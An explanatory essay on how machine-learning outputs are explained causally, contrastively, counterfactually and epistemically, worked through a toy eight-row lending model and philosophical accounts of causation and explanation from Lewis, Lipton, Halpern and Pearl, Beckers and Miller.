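# Causal, Contrastive, Counterfactual and Epistemic Explanations of Machine-Learning Outputs

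## Four questions about one decision

A machine-learning model is a function that turns inputs, called features, into an output. For a loan application, the features might be income, age and years in the same job. The output may be a category such as "refuse", a number such as a 12% chance of default, or a passage of text. During training, an algorithm produces the trained model by adjusting the function until its outputs fit a set of past cases, such as old loans with a record of who repaid. A large neural network contains millions or billions of adjusted numbers, and nobody, including its builders, can tell from reading them why an applicant got a particular answer. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to explain such outputs.

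People want them for different purposes. Developers ask whether a system works as intended and whether it complies with the law, while the person on the receiving end asks "Am I being treated fairly?" or what to do differently next time, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, observe. For Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, the evidence came from interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. Users, these designers reported, wanted grounds for accepting or overruling a recommendation, a sense of where the system fails, and hints on how to work with it or correct it. One designer worked on a tool that warned of late deliveries. Its users needed the reason for a warning because the reason fixed their next step: nobody can do anything about a storm, but a phone call may clear up a smaller problem. (These are designers'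 reports about users, so they are second-hand.)

According to the psychological research reviewed in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), people ask for explanations mainly to learn, and mostly when something has surprised them. But people also use explanations to persuade and to assign blame, and then the giver and the receiver may want different things. Miller notes that if a system's explanations are meant to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could serve that goal better than the true cause. A borrower with a refusal letter therefore has good reason to worry that the explanation in it is not the true one.

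### The lending tool

Suppose a lender has trained a model on three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a steady job, a deposit, and a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not). The model approves applicants who have both a job and a deposit, refers other applicants with a guarantor to a loan officer, and refuses the rest. The features allow eight kinds of applicant, so a table of eight rows can show everything the model does.

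| Row | Steady job | Deposit | Guarantor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | approve |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | refer |
| 4 (the applicant) | yes | no | no | refuse |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | refer |
| 6 | no | yes | no | refuse |
| 7 | no | no | yes | refer |
| 8 | no | no | no | refuse |

The applicant in row 4 has a job, no deposit and no guarantor, and the tool outputs "refuse". A reader can check every claim about this toy model by eye, whereas real credit models have far more features and their full tables would be too large to print.

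What caused the refusal? A causal explanation states what brought an output about. Here, the applicant was refused because they had neither a deposit nor a guarantor, and either one would have prevented the refusal (rows 2 and 3). The job is not part of the explanation, because the same applicant without a job is also refused (row 8).

A contrastive explanation answers a question such as "Why refusal rather than approval?" It compares the outcome that occurred (the fact) with an alternative the questioner has in mind (the foil). Here, the answer is that the applicant had no deposit. The missing guarantor is not part of the answer, because a guarantor would have led to a referral, not an approval. If the applicant had asked "Why refusal rather than referral?", the answer would have been the missing guarantor instead of the missing deposit.

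A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. For row 4, the tool would have approved the loan if there had been a deposit, and would have passed the case to an officer if there had been a guarantor. This explanation draws on the same rows as the causal one, which is almost unavoidable in so small a tool, but it describes cases that did not happen. An applicant may read it as a list of things to try.

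The fourth question is how much confidence the output deserves. An epistemic explanation, as the term is used here, answers this and states what that confidence rests on. Here "refuse" follows from the three answers with certainty, but the judgement that the applicant is a bad risk is only as good as the lender's records of similar borrowers. The table doesn't show how good those records are. Two lenders could have identical tables, one based on 50,000 loans and the other on only 60, and the second lender's refusal would deserve much less confidence. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) includes a guide that matches users' questions to technical methods, and lists an uncertainty estimate for each prediction among the answers to questions about performance.

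The tool has three outputs to keep contrastive and counterfactual explanations distinct. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that the two are distinct when there are several possible outputs, but that the distinction blurs when there are only two. Without the referral, "why not approval?" and "what would have changed it?" would both lead only to the deposit.

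### The model and the world

All four answers above are about the tool, but each question can also be read as a question about borrowers. What makes the tool output "refuse" can differ from what makes people default, so a correct answer to one question can be a false answer to the other.

The lack of a deposit helped to bring about the refusal, but it may not cause anyone to default. People who manage to save may also manage to repay, in which case a deposit is a sign of a careful borrower and does not itself make repayment more likely. Suppose the applicant borrows the deposit from a brother. The tool moves from row 4 to row 2 and approves the loan, but the applicant is no more likely to repay than before, and perhaps less likely, with two debts instead of one. So "a deposit would have made the difference" is true of the tool's output but not of repayment.

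The same gap appears in a medical example from König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. A hospital wants to admit visitors without a recent Covid test only if a model classifies them as low-risk, and the model relies partly on symptoms. Cough drops suppress the symptoms, so they can change the prediction without affecting the infection. König and colleagues call a change in the prediction acceptance and a change in the real condition improvement. They show that standard counterfactual explanations target only acceptance, and so may recommend the cough drops.

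Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use different symbols for a person's true features and the values typed into the computer. In the lending case, the applicant's savings are a true feature, and the "yes" in the deposit box is a typed value. Changing the box changes the output, whatever the applicant's actual savings. Janzing and colleagues argue that we can therefore find an input's effect on the output without knowing how job, savings and family support affect each other in life, because the only causal fact required is that the inputs determine the output. Questions about default are harder to answer because they require an experiment, or assumptions about what causes what among borrowers.

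Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the difference exact by defining what it would take for a feature not to matter. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the list of feature values and $x_{-j}$ for the same list without feature $j$. The feature is irrelevant to the model if some function $g$ of the other features does the whole job:

$$f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

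It is causally irrelevant to the real outcome $Y$ if setting it from outside, which the notation writes as "do", never alters the probabilities of $Y$:

$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = a)) = P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = b)) \quad \text{for all values } a, b.$$

For the first test, we can compare rows 2 and 4, which differ only in the deposit and have different outputs, so the deposit affects the tool's output. The second test would require giving deposits to some borrowers and not to others, then waiting to see who repaid. A factor can affect repayment without affecting the output, or the reverse. Serious illness may well cause defaults, but it is not one of the tool's features, so it cannot directly affect the output.

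Which reading people need depends on what they are trying to do. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of scoring feature importance. One credits only the features the model uses, while the other spreads credit to any features that correlate with those. On a large set of peer-to-peer loans, they ranked each applicant's features by both scores and set the top-ranked ones to their average values. Changing the features ranked highest by the first score lowered the predicted risk of default far more, which is what an applicant facing that particular model would want. They then took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The second ranking recovered more of the 40, which suits a biologist looking for genes, who cares little which of several correlated genes one model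 uses.

The gene result is weaker support for explaining the world than it may seem. Chen and colleagues simulated the drug response, so they knew in advance which genes were causes. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) makes clear that, outside a simulation, scores that follow the data reveal only associations unless one adds further assumptions.

People often confuse the two readings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects statements from published applied papers that treat a feature's score as its importance for "the underlying phenomenon", and finds that no standard scoring method supports them without strong extra assumptions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that XAI by default explains the model, not the world. It describes a loan model in which age scores as important although age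 has no relation to loan default. The model uses age to subtract age-related variation from other features that do predict default. Someone who read the score as a fact about borrowers would wrongly conclude that age affects repayment.

Karimi (2026) goes further in *Position*, arguing that every question in explainable AI is fundamentally causal and that only the true causal model of the relevant system can answer it fully. For "Why are most successful applicants male?" that system is the world, while for a question about a model's internal workings it is the model. This view can be reconciled with that of Janzing and colleagues. The eight-row table is already a complete causal model of the lending tool, so an applicant who asks only about the output needs nothing more. A causal model of borrowers becomes necessary when the question is about default, or when changing one feature would change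 another, as when a guarantor withdraws because the applicant has lost a job.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of these terms are older than machine learning. The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and he developed David Hume's idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. Peter Lipton supplied the words "fact" and "foil". Psychologists, from Fritz Heider onwards, studied how people pick out causes for each other's behaviour, and Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl wrote definitions of causation that computer scientists can apply. AI researchers worked on explanation in the 1980s, for expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules. Interest revived around 2016, when DARPA, the American military research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI and the European Union adopted its data-protection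 law, the GDPR. Researchers in this revival borrowed little from the older work. As Mittelstadt and colleagues put it, machine-learning researchers had "re-purposed" the word "explanation", mostly to mean simplified approximations of complicated models.

Tim Miller's review, which appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019, did most to bring the two literatures together. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications and found that people want contrastive explanations, select one or two causes from many, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and explain things to each other in a kind of conversation. The first finding started a line of research on contrastive explanation in AI, but it has not held up as a general rule for designing explanations. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six explanations that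 varied in contrast and selectivity, and found that the contrastive ones were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand. The third finding leaves room for epistemic explanations, because it concerns statistics as an answer to "why did this happen?", and an applicant who asks how sure the lender is has asked a different question. Interest in that question came largely from research on human-computer interaction, where Brian Lim and Anind Dey had collected users' questions about context-aware applications and included certainty among the types.

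The division into four is a working one that no standards body or research community has agreed on. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, discusses a rejected job applicant named Nora and lists causal, counterfactual, correlational and contrastive patterns, but no epistemic kind. Other researchers sort explanations by method or by audience, and they use "explainable" and "interpretable" inconsistently. Karimi remarks that there is no consensus among the field's attempts at explainability.

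## Causal explanations: what brought the output about

The lending tool refused the applicant in row 4 because they had neither a deposit nor a guarantor. We could see that by comparing a few rows. In other cases, two people can look at the same rows and disagree about the cause, so computer scientists have looked for an exact definition. The most influential one comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl and has gone through three versions.

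### Causal models and the but-for test

Halpern and Pearl start from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables plus equations that fix the values of some variables from the values of others. Variables that get their values from outside the model are called exogenous, and the rest are endogenous. In the lending tool, the exogenous part is whatever led the applicant to fill in the form as they did. The job $J$, the deposit $D$ and the guarantor $G$ are endogenous, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let $N$ be 1 if the tool does not refuse the applicant (it approves or refers them) and 0 if it does. Then

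$$N = (J \wedge D) \vee G,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The equation works in one direction only: the three features fix $N$, and $N$ fixes none of them.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. Formally, it replaces the variable's own equation with that value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a lawn sprinkler to illustrate how this differs from observation. How long the sprinkler runs depends on the season, and so does the rainfall. If we only observe days when it ran for ten minutes, the slipperiness of the pavement partly reflects the rain at those times of year. If we turn the sprinkler on for ten minutes ourselves, its running time no longer depends on the season, and we can find out what the sprinkler itself does to the pavement.

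With interventions defined, the simplest test of causation is easy to state. Lawyers call it the but-for test: but for this factor, would the outcome have happened? In the notation of Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, $X = x$ is a but-for cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if both occurred and there is some other value $x'$ for which

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x']\, \neg\varphi.$$

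Here $M$ is the model and $u$ is the setting of the exogenous variables. The line means "in this model and this situation, setting $X$ to $x'$ makes $\varphi$ false".

By this test, the missing deposit and the missing guarantor in row 4 are both causes of the refusal, and the job is not.

### Where the test fails

The applicant in row 1 has a job, a deposit and a guarantor, and the tool did not refuse them. If they had lacked only the job or only the deposit, the guarantor would still have got them a referral. If they had lacked only the guarantor, the tool would still have approved them. No factor passes the but-for test, so by that test nothing caused this applicant to escape refusal, even though the tool refuses an applicant with none of the three.

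Whether the but-for test fails depends on which outcome the question is about. In row 1, the job and the deposit are both but-for causes of "approved", but "not refused" has no but-for cause because there are two routes to it and either would have been enough.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) uses a hiring example to show how the but-for test can miss a cause. A firm hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy rejects everyone who is religious, and Cindy rejects everyone who is not. Billy rejects a religious candidate, but Cindy would have rejected the same candidate for not being religious. By the but-for test, and any fairness test built on it, religion made no difference, even though Billy rejected the candidate for being religious.

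### Two versions of the remedy

Halpern and Pearl address this problem by applying the but-for test while holding some other facts fixed or setting them aside. The versions of their definition differ in which facts can be treated this way.

The 2005 version lets us consider circumstances that did not occur. If we remove the guarantor from row 1, so that $G = 0$, the deposit makes the difference between approval and refusal. The deposit by itself is therefore a cause of not being refused, and so is the job, for the same reason. The guarantor is also a cause, since we can remove the deposit instead.

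Without some restriction, this freedom would produce too many causes. Halpern discusses a prisoner who dies if one man loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third loads and fires his own. The equation has the same form as the one for $N$, so the same problem arises in row 3, where the applicant has a job and a guarantor but no deposit. The original 2001 definition would count the job as a cause of escaping refusal, because the job would matter if there were a deposit and no guarantor. But there was no deposit, so the job made no difference. The 2005 version therefore also requires that the supposed cause still be enough for the outcome when only some of the imagined changes are made. If the guarantor is removed but the deposit is still missing, the tool refuses the applicant despite the job, so the job no longer counts as a cause.

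Halpern's modified definition, from 2015, is simpler. It lets one freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. A factor or set of factors is a cause if changing it would then have changed the outcome, provided that no smaller part of the set would do. In row 1, removing the deposit and the guarantor together leads to refusal (row 4), and so does removing the job and the guarantor together (row 6). Removing the job and the deposit leads only to a referral (row 7). So there are two joint causes, deposit with guarantor and job with guarantor, and each single factor is only part of a cause.

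Neither answer is obviously right. People do say "You weren't refused, because you had a deposit", and the 2005 version matches that usage. The modified version, unlike the 2005 one, shows how the factors combine. The guarantor belongs to both joint causes because it can do alone what the job and the deposit can only do together. The modified version also avoids some odd results. If one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2, the older definitions don't count the loser's two voters as causes of the victory, but they do count them if a third candidate enters and gets no votes. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right, and settles for showing that a definition is useful.

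Under both versions, what counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. In Halpern's main example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, it can't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. It needs further variables for whose rock hit to identify Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, as the cause.

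The same thing happens with the lending tool. Suppose the program first checks for a job and a deposit, and looks for a guarantor only if that check fails. We add one variable for "the approval rule applied" and another for "the referral rule applied". In row 1 the approval rule applied and the referral rule did not. If we hold the referral rule at "did not apply" and remove the deposit, the applicant is refused. The deposit is now a cause by itself, as is the job, while the guarantor is not part of any cause, because the program never looked for one. A program that checked for the guarantor first could refuse exactly the same people, and there the guarantor would be the cause. So we can't always tell which input caused an output from a complete table of inputs and outputs, even though the table shows what would happen if any input changed.

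Researchers have begun to build the modified condition into explanation software. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) applies it to abstract argumentation, in which a program represents a debate as a network of arguments that attack one another and computes which of them stand. Sometimes one argument protects a conclusion and a second would protect it if the first were removed. Earlier methods removed the first argument, and because the conclusion still stood, they did not count that argument as a cause. Liu and colleagues hold the backup route in its actual, inactive state, so that removing the first argument makes the conclusion fall and the argument counts as a cause.

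### What the listener already knows

A cause is not yet an explanation. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, give explanation its own definition, which depends on what the listener knows. They represent that knowledge as the set of situations the listener considers possible. A fact explains an outcome for this listener if it meets four conditions:

- The outcome holds in every situation the listener considers possible.
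- Wherever the proposed explanation is true in those situations, it is enough to cause the outcome.
- It contains nothing superfluous.
- The listener thinks it may be true but does not already know that it is.

A loan officer knows the tool's rule and hears that it has refused someone, but has not seen the file. The applicant must be in row 4, 6 or 8, none of which has a guarantor. The officer can already work out that a guarantor was missing, so being told this explains nothing. "They had no deposit" does explain the refusal, since it is true in rows 4 and 8 and false in row 6. "They had no job" would qualify too, because the basic definition does not require an explanation to be true. Halpern and Pearl say this requirement is easy to add, and adding it leaves only the missing deposit.

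The applicant is in the opposite position. They know that they have no deposit and no guarantor, but they don't know the rule. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about asbestos but not about his job needs to hear about the job, while someone who knows about the job needs to hear what asbestos does to lungs. Likewise, "refused because you had no deposit and no guarantor" helps the applicant by telling them that these two things count. If they know both their file and the rule, there is no explanation left to give them, although the causes of the refusal are the same.

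It follows that no program can work out the best causal explanation from the model alone. It also needs a description of the person asking, or at least a guess. (This dependence on knowledge is a separate matter from epistemic explanation, which concerns how far the output deserves to be believed.)

The definition also allows partial explanations. Victoria's holiday in the Canary Islands explains her tan only if it was sunny there. If the chance of sun is 0.9, the holiday is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9. More worryingly, as Halpern and Pearl themselves point out, the definition lets one create an explanation by naming an unknown factor. Doctors do this when they name a cluster of symptoms and then explain the symptoms by the name. A lender that blames a refusal on "an insufficient internal score" may be doing much the same.

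### Causes without equations

The definitions so far require an explicit causal model. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) removes that requirement. It defines $A$ as a cause of $B$ if both are true and there is some further true fact $C$ such that, if $A$ had been false and $C$ still true, $B$ would have been false. As before, $A$ must contain nothing superfluous. The missing deposit in row 4 meets this definition without needing $C$. For the broken bottle, $C$ is the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it.

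This definition works with any account of what would have happened, including David Lewis's, which uses the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. It gives the same results as the modified definition when the facts allowed as $C$ are limited to plain statements about the values of variables. It also covers causes that the older definition could not express, such as a person's beliefs or an either-or condition.

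The new version can also handle backtracking, where imagining a change means imagining a different past that led up to it. For example, if the applicant had had a deposit, perhaps they would have been earning more for years. An intervention leaves this out because it changes the deposit and nothing before it. Lewis's approach allows backtracking, and the choice of $C$ controls how much. Adding "and their earnings were the same" to $C$ rules out the higher earnings.

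Halpern and Pass illustrate another use of $C$ with a loan decision in which gender affects the outcome both through salary and through a prejudice about who is reliable. Holding perceived reliability fixed isolates gender's effect through salary.

This flexibility means that someone has to decide which facts may serve as $C$. If any "either-or" statement is allowed, everything becomes a cause of everything, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge. Even sensible restrictions can change what counts as a cause. For example, Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a 100-digit code. Under the older definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion, because some code would have worked. Under the new one, without "either-or" facts, the answer depends on what he would actually have entered, and if he did not know the code, running away was not a cause. Halpern and Pass think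 this answer is more reasonable, but they prefer the older definition's answer when the code is a single digit.

They apply the same approach to explanation, which remains relative to what the listener knows. Under their starting definition, a fact the listener already knows can still be an explanation, but a trivial one. For the loan officer, the missing guarantor would be a trivial explanation of the refusal.

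### Experiments on the model and on the world

All these definitions take the causal facts as given. Anyone who can run a trained model can find out how its output depends on its inputs, because the inputs can be set exactly. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, applies the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for a proper intervention to machine learning. Setting an input overrides whatever would otherwise have determined its value. The change can affect the output only through the model's function, and it can be made without disturbing any other part of the system. Someone testing the lending tool can change the deposit box, note the output, change it back and try the next box, until all eight rows are done.

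None of this is guaranteed with borrowers. The deposit borrowed from a brother breaks one of Woodward's conditions, because the debt to the brother affects repayment independently of the deposit. A researcher also cannot both give a person a deposit and withhold it to compare the results. A lender could run a randomised experiment on many borrowers, but this would show only the deposit's average effect, not its effect on any one of them. Kaddour and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on causal assumptions instead often cannot test them against the data.

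*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes many explanation methods as ways of uncovering a model's causal properties, including feature attributions, which vary the inputs to study the effect on outputs. Beckers, however, calls attributions purely associational. The disagreement is partly about whether "causal" refers to the model or the world, because Beckers reserves the word for explanations that guide action in the world.

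### Beckers's account

Beckers's own example is a loan that is granted when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit, and people with savings above a million also rent a safety deposit box at the bank. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a learning algorithm might pick up the rule "box, therefore loan". As a summary of the records the rule is accurate, but it would be absurd to advise applicants to rent a box. (If the lender let the learned rule make the decisions, renting a box would work, though it would make nobody a better borrower.)

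Beckers argues that explanations meant to guide action need a causal model of the world, and defines three kinds.

A sufficient explanation gives conditions that guarantee an outcome. Suppose a woman with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 is told that these are enough for the loan. This is true because they give her savings of 40,000. She concludes that she has savings to spare, spends 20,000, and is refused. The explanation was true only as long as she didn't spend the savings. Beckers therefore requires an explanation to list the variables that must not be interfered with.

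A counterfactual explanation describes what change would have altered the outcome, and it can mislead in the same way when one input affects another. Suppose an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 is refused. With savings held fixed, they would have needed an income of just over 100,000. But higher income also raises savings, and with that effect included, just over 85,000 would have been enough. Both figures are correct, but each is misleading unless the applicant knows whether savings were held fixed.

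Actual causes fall between sufficient explanations and but-for causes. For Beckers, a factor is an actual cause if it belongs to a sufficient explanation with no superfluous parts, and some other value of the factor would not have served as well. An applicant with an income of 250,000 and an initial deposit of 50,000 would have got the loan at any income, so income fails the but-for test. It is still an actual cause, because an income of 250,000 guarantees the loan whatever happens to the savings, while an income of 200,000 does not. This matters to an applicant who plans to take a lower-paid job and spend their savings.

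On this account, all three factors in row 1 of the lending tool are causes, but they are grouped differently than under Halpern's modified definition. The job and the deposit together guarantee that the tool will not refuse, and so does the guarantor alone. Each of these is a sufficient reason, meaning a minimal set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. Halpern's joint causes are the minimal sets whose removal would have led to refusal. Applicants need the sufficient reasons to know what they can rely on, and the joint causes to know which losses would lead to refusal.

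Beckers also proves that many of his distinctions disappear if the inputs do not affect one another. The different notions of sufficiency become equivalent, and so do the different readings of a counterfactual. This condition holds in the lending tool, where ticking one box does not alter another, but it rarely holds in people's lives. Much work on explanation assumes the condition, which hides the distinctions that arise without it.

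### How researchers have combined causality and explanation

A common classification makes the same distinction between the model and the world. Observational methods report patterns in inputs and outputs without a causal model. *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines two kinds of causal method. Internally causal methods measure the direct effect of the input features on the output. Externally causal methods measure the indirect effect of real-world concepts, which may not be inputs. For the lending tool, an internally causal method would measure the effect of the deposit box, whereas an externally causal one might measure the effect of a family's wealth, which affects both the deposit and the chance of finding a guarantor.

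External explanations are easier to understand, but they are harder to get right because they depend on a causal model of the world. The thesis reduces this difficulty with a method that uses an incomplete causal model and gives upper and lower bounds instead of an exact answer. Sani and colleagues (2025), by contrast, try to learn the causal graph from data in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. They allow for unmeasured common causes and aim to separate features that influence a prediction from those that are only associated with it.

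Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed 51 peer-reviewed publications and found three views of how causality relates to explainable AI. Some researchers criticise explainable AI for lacking causality. Others use explanations of models to suggest causal hypotheses that scientists can test by experiment. A third group treats causality as the foundation of explainable AI, and either borrows its tools or regards access to a system's causal model as an explanation in itself. Carloni and colleagues prefer the third view. Their search covered only publications that mention both causality and explainable AI, so it cannot show how much other researchers in the field care about causality.

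They also warn that the two fields use "counterfactual" differently. In explainable AI, it usually means the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction. In Pearl's theory, it means what would have happened in this particular case if something had been different, including all the consequences of that difference. In Beckers's example, the two meanings lead to different incomes, 100,000 and 85,000.

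### Can a black box have causes?

A black-box model's outputs can have causes even if the model learned only from associations. The lending tool's rule could rest on pure coincidence, and typing "yes" in the deposit box would still turn the row 4 refusal into an approval every time. Pearl ranks causal questions on a ladder, from seeing to doing to imagining, and puts conventional machine learning on the lowest rung because it learns from associations. That is a good reason to distrust what a model implies about borrowers, but not to doubt that its own outputs can be explained causally.

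Buijsman objects instead that a trained model is a mathematical function, and that software in general is an abstract specification that many machines can run. Abstract objects do not cause anything, so strictly speaking the model contains no causes. Buijsman still accepts most of the ways people explain models, because outputs depend mathematically on inputs. But mathematical relations can often be read both ways, so he has to say why people explain outputs by inputs and never the reverse. His answer is that any machine running the program has to process the input before it can produce the output.

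Karimi takes the opposite view and treats the model itself as a causal system. In a neural network, the layers and the output are the endogenous variables, the input comes from outside, and the network's computations are the structural equations. Karimi proves that only the true causal model can fully explain an output, but the proof depends heavily on his definitions, because he counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches what the true causal model predicts. Experiments give a better reason to treat the model as a causal system, since researchers can change an input or an internal value and watch what happens.

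The reply succeeds for the question an applicant asks. A computer running a program refused them on a particular day, and Buijsman accepts that this was a causal process. He also accepts that experiments on the running program give the right answers about the abstract model if there are no bugs or faults. The causal view has the advantage when there is a fault. If a broken web form dropped the applicant's "yes" for the deposit, the function correctly maps the resulting file to "refuse", and only the history of the running system explains why a person with a deposit was turned down.

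A system can be open to experiment and still be hard to understand. Karimi concedes that nobody can follow billions of small computations, and that researchers need to group them into larger units that people can grasp. Limited access also restricts what people can learn. An outsider who can only submit applications to the lending tool can reconstruct the whole table and use it to identify every but-for cause and joint cause among the inputs. But they would have to see inside the program to tell whether it ever checked the guarantor in row 1.

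## Contrastive explanations: why this output rather than that one

The missing deposit and the missing guarantor both caused the refusal in row 4, and the definitions of cause do not rank one above the other. Which one to cite depends on the foil, the outcome the applicant expected instead. The missing deposit explains why the applicant was refused rather than approved, and the missing guarantor explains why the applicant was refused rather than referred.

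In a well-known example, a journalist asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, credits the philosopher Alan Garfinkel with noticing that this answers a different question. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

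### Why a question carries a contrast

According to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a why-question has a topic (what needs explaining) and a contrast class (the alternatives the questioner has in mind). The questioner assumes that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and wants a relevant fact that accounts for this. "Why did the tool refuse me?" is therefore incomplete without a contrast class. If the class includes both approval and referral, the answer has to mention both the deposit and the guarantor, which makes it the same as the causal explanation of the refusal.

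In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis gives a more practical reason. A car crash results from an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and countless earlier events, so nobody can answer a why-question completely, and people need ways to show which causes they want to know about. One way is to say "rather than", which asks for causes of the event that would not also have been causes of the alternative. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne over the others because it would have been a cause of visiting any of them.

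Lewis distinguished contrastive why-questions from plain ones, and used the distinction to show how chance events can be explained. If an outcome is truly random, its causal history is the same as the one an alternative outcome would have had, so nothing explains why it happened *rather than* the alternative. We can still explain the outcome by describing what led up to it. The same would hold for a chatbot that chose each word by a truly random draw from a weighted list. We could explain why a word was likely, but not why the draw produced it rather than another word on the list.

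Dennis Temple objected that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", so contrastive questions are ordinary why-questions about a longer statement. Peter Lipton replied that people who ask "rather than" want less than an explanation of that whole statement. Miller supports Lipton with a toy program that sorts pictures of small creatures by their legs, eyes, wings and stinger. Bees and flies have the same number of legs and eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. Someone who knows only that the creature in a picture has four wings can explain why the output was "bee" rather than "fly", even though they can't give all the causes of "bee".

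### The difference condition

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that Lewis's test lets in too many causes. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still pass the test, because it would have been a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The same problem arises with the lending tool. The missing guarantor passes the test because it is a cause of the refusal and would not have been a cause of an approval. But it doesn't help to explain why the tool refused the applicant rather than approving them, because approval never depends on a guarantor.

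Lipton's alternative is the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must point to something that helped to cause P and that has no counterpart among the events leading up to Q's failure to happen. The Monash invitation therefore explains Lewis's choice only if Oxford did not invite him. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, only if Jones did not have syphilis. Lipton compares this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurred with a similar case where it did not.

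The condition is easy to apply to two applicants. Suppose our applicant's colleague, in row 2, had a job and a deposit but no guarantor, and got the loan. The applicant's lack of a deposit was a cause of the refusal, and the colleague had one, so that lack explains the contrast. Neither had a guarantor, so the lack of a guarantor doesn't explain it.

The difference condition is harder to apply when the contrast is between one applicant's actual outcome and one that never happened. Lipton admits this about a thermometer, where a rise in temperature explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but there is no second case in which to look for a missing counterpart. He also leaves open what to do when two cases differ in several ways, and whether the missing counterpart must be something that would have caused the foil. Both questions arise if the colleague is in row 1 and has a guarantor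 as well as a deposit. The applicant has neither, and both absences caused the refusal, so the difference condition alone does not rule out the missing guarantor as an explanation.

### Miller's structural-model account

Miller restates the difference condition using Halpern and Pearl's causal models, and this version gives definite answers in these cases. He distinguishes two kinds of question. A counterfactual question, "Why P rather than Q?", compares what happened in one case with an outcome that did not happen. A bi-factual question, "Why P here but Q there?", compares two actual cases.

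In answer to a one-case question, a contrastive cause is a pair

$$\langle X = x,\; X = y \rangle,$$

where $X$ is one or more variables, $x$ their actual values and $y$ the values that go with the foil. The pair must meet five conditions:

- $X = x$ is at least part of a cause of the fact.
- The foil did not occur.
- In some changed version of the case, $X = y$ is at least part of a cause of the foil.
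- Every variable in $X$ has a different value in $x$ and in $y$. (This is the difference condition.)
- No larger set of variables would also meet the first four conditions.

In row 4, the causes of the refusal are $D = 0$ (no deposit) and $G = 0$ (no guarantor), and the foil is approval. In the changed case where the applicant has a deposit, $D = 1$ is a cause of the approval, so the pair $\langle D = 0, D = 1 \rangle$ qualifies. The guarantor fails the third condition because having one is never a cause of approval.

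When the foil is referral, the pair $\langle G = 0, G = 1 \rangle$ qualifies, because a guarantor would have caused a referral. The missing deposit fails the difference condition because it has the same value in both cases. It is a cause of the refusal, but it would also have been a cause of the referral, since an applicant with a job, a guarantor and a deposit is approved instead.

Miller also defines contrastive explanation. Like Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation, his definition depends on what the listener already knows. If the sorting program answers "unknown" when shown a picture of a spider that has lost a leg, the contrastive explanation is that the creature has seven legs and a spider needs eight. The plain explanation would mention only the seven legs.

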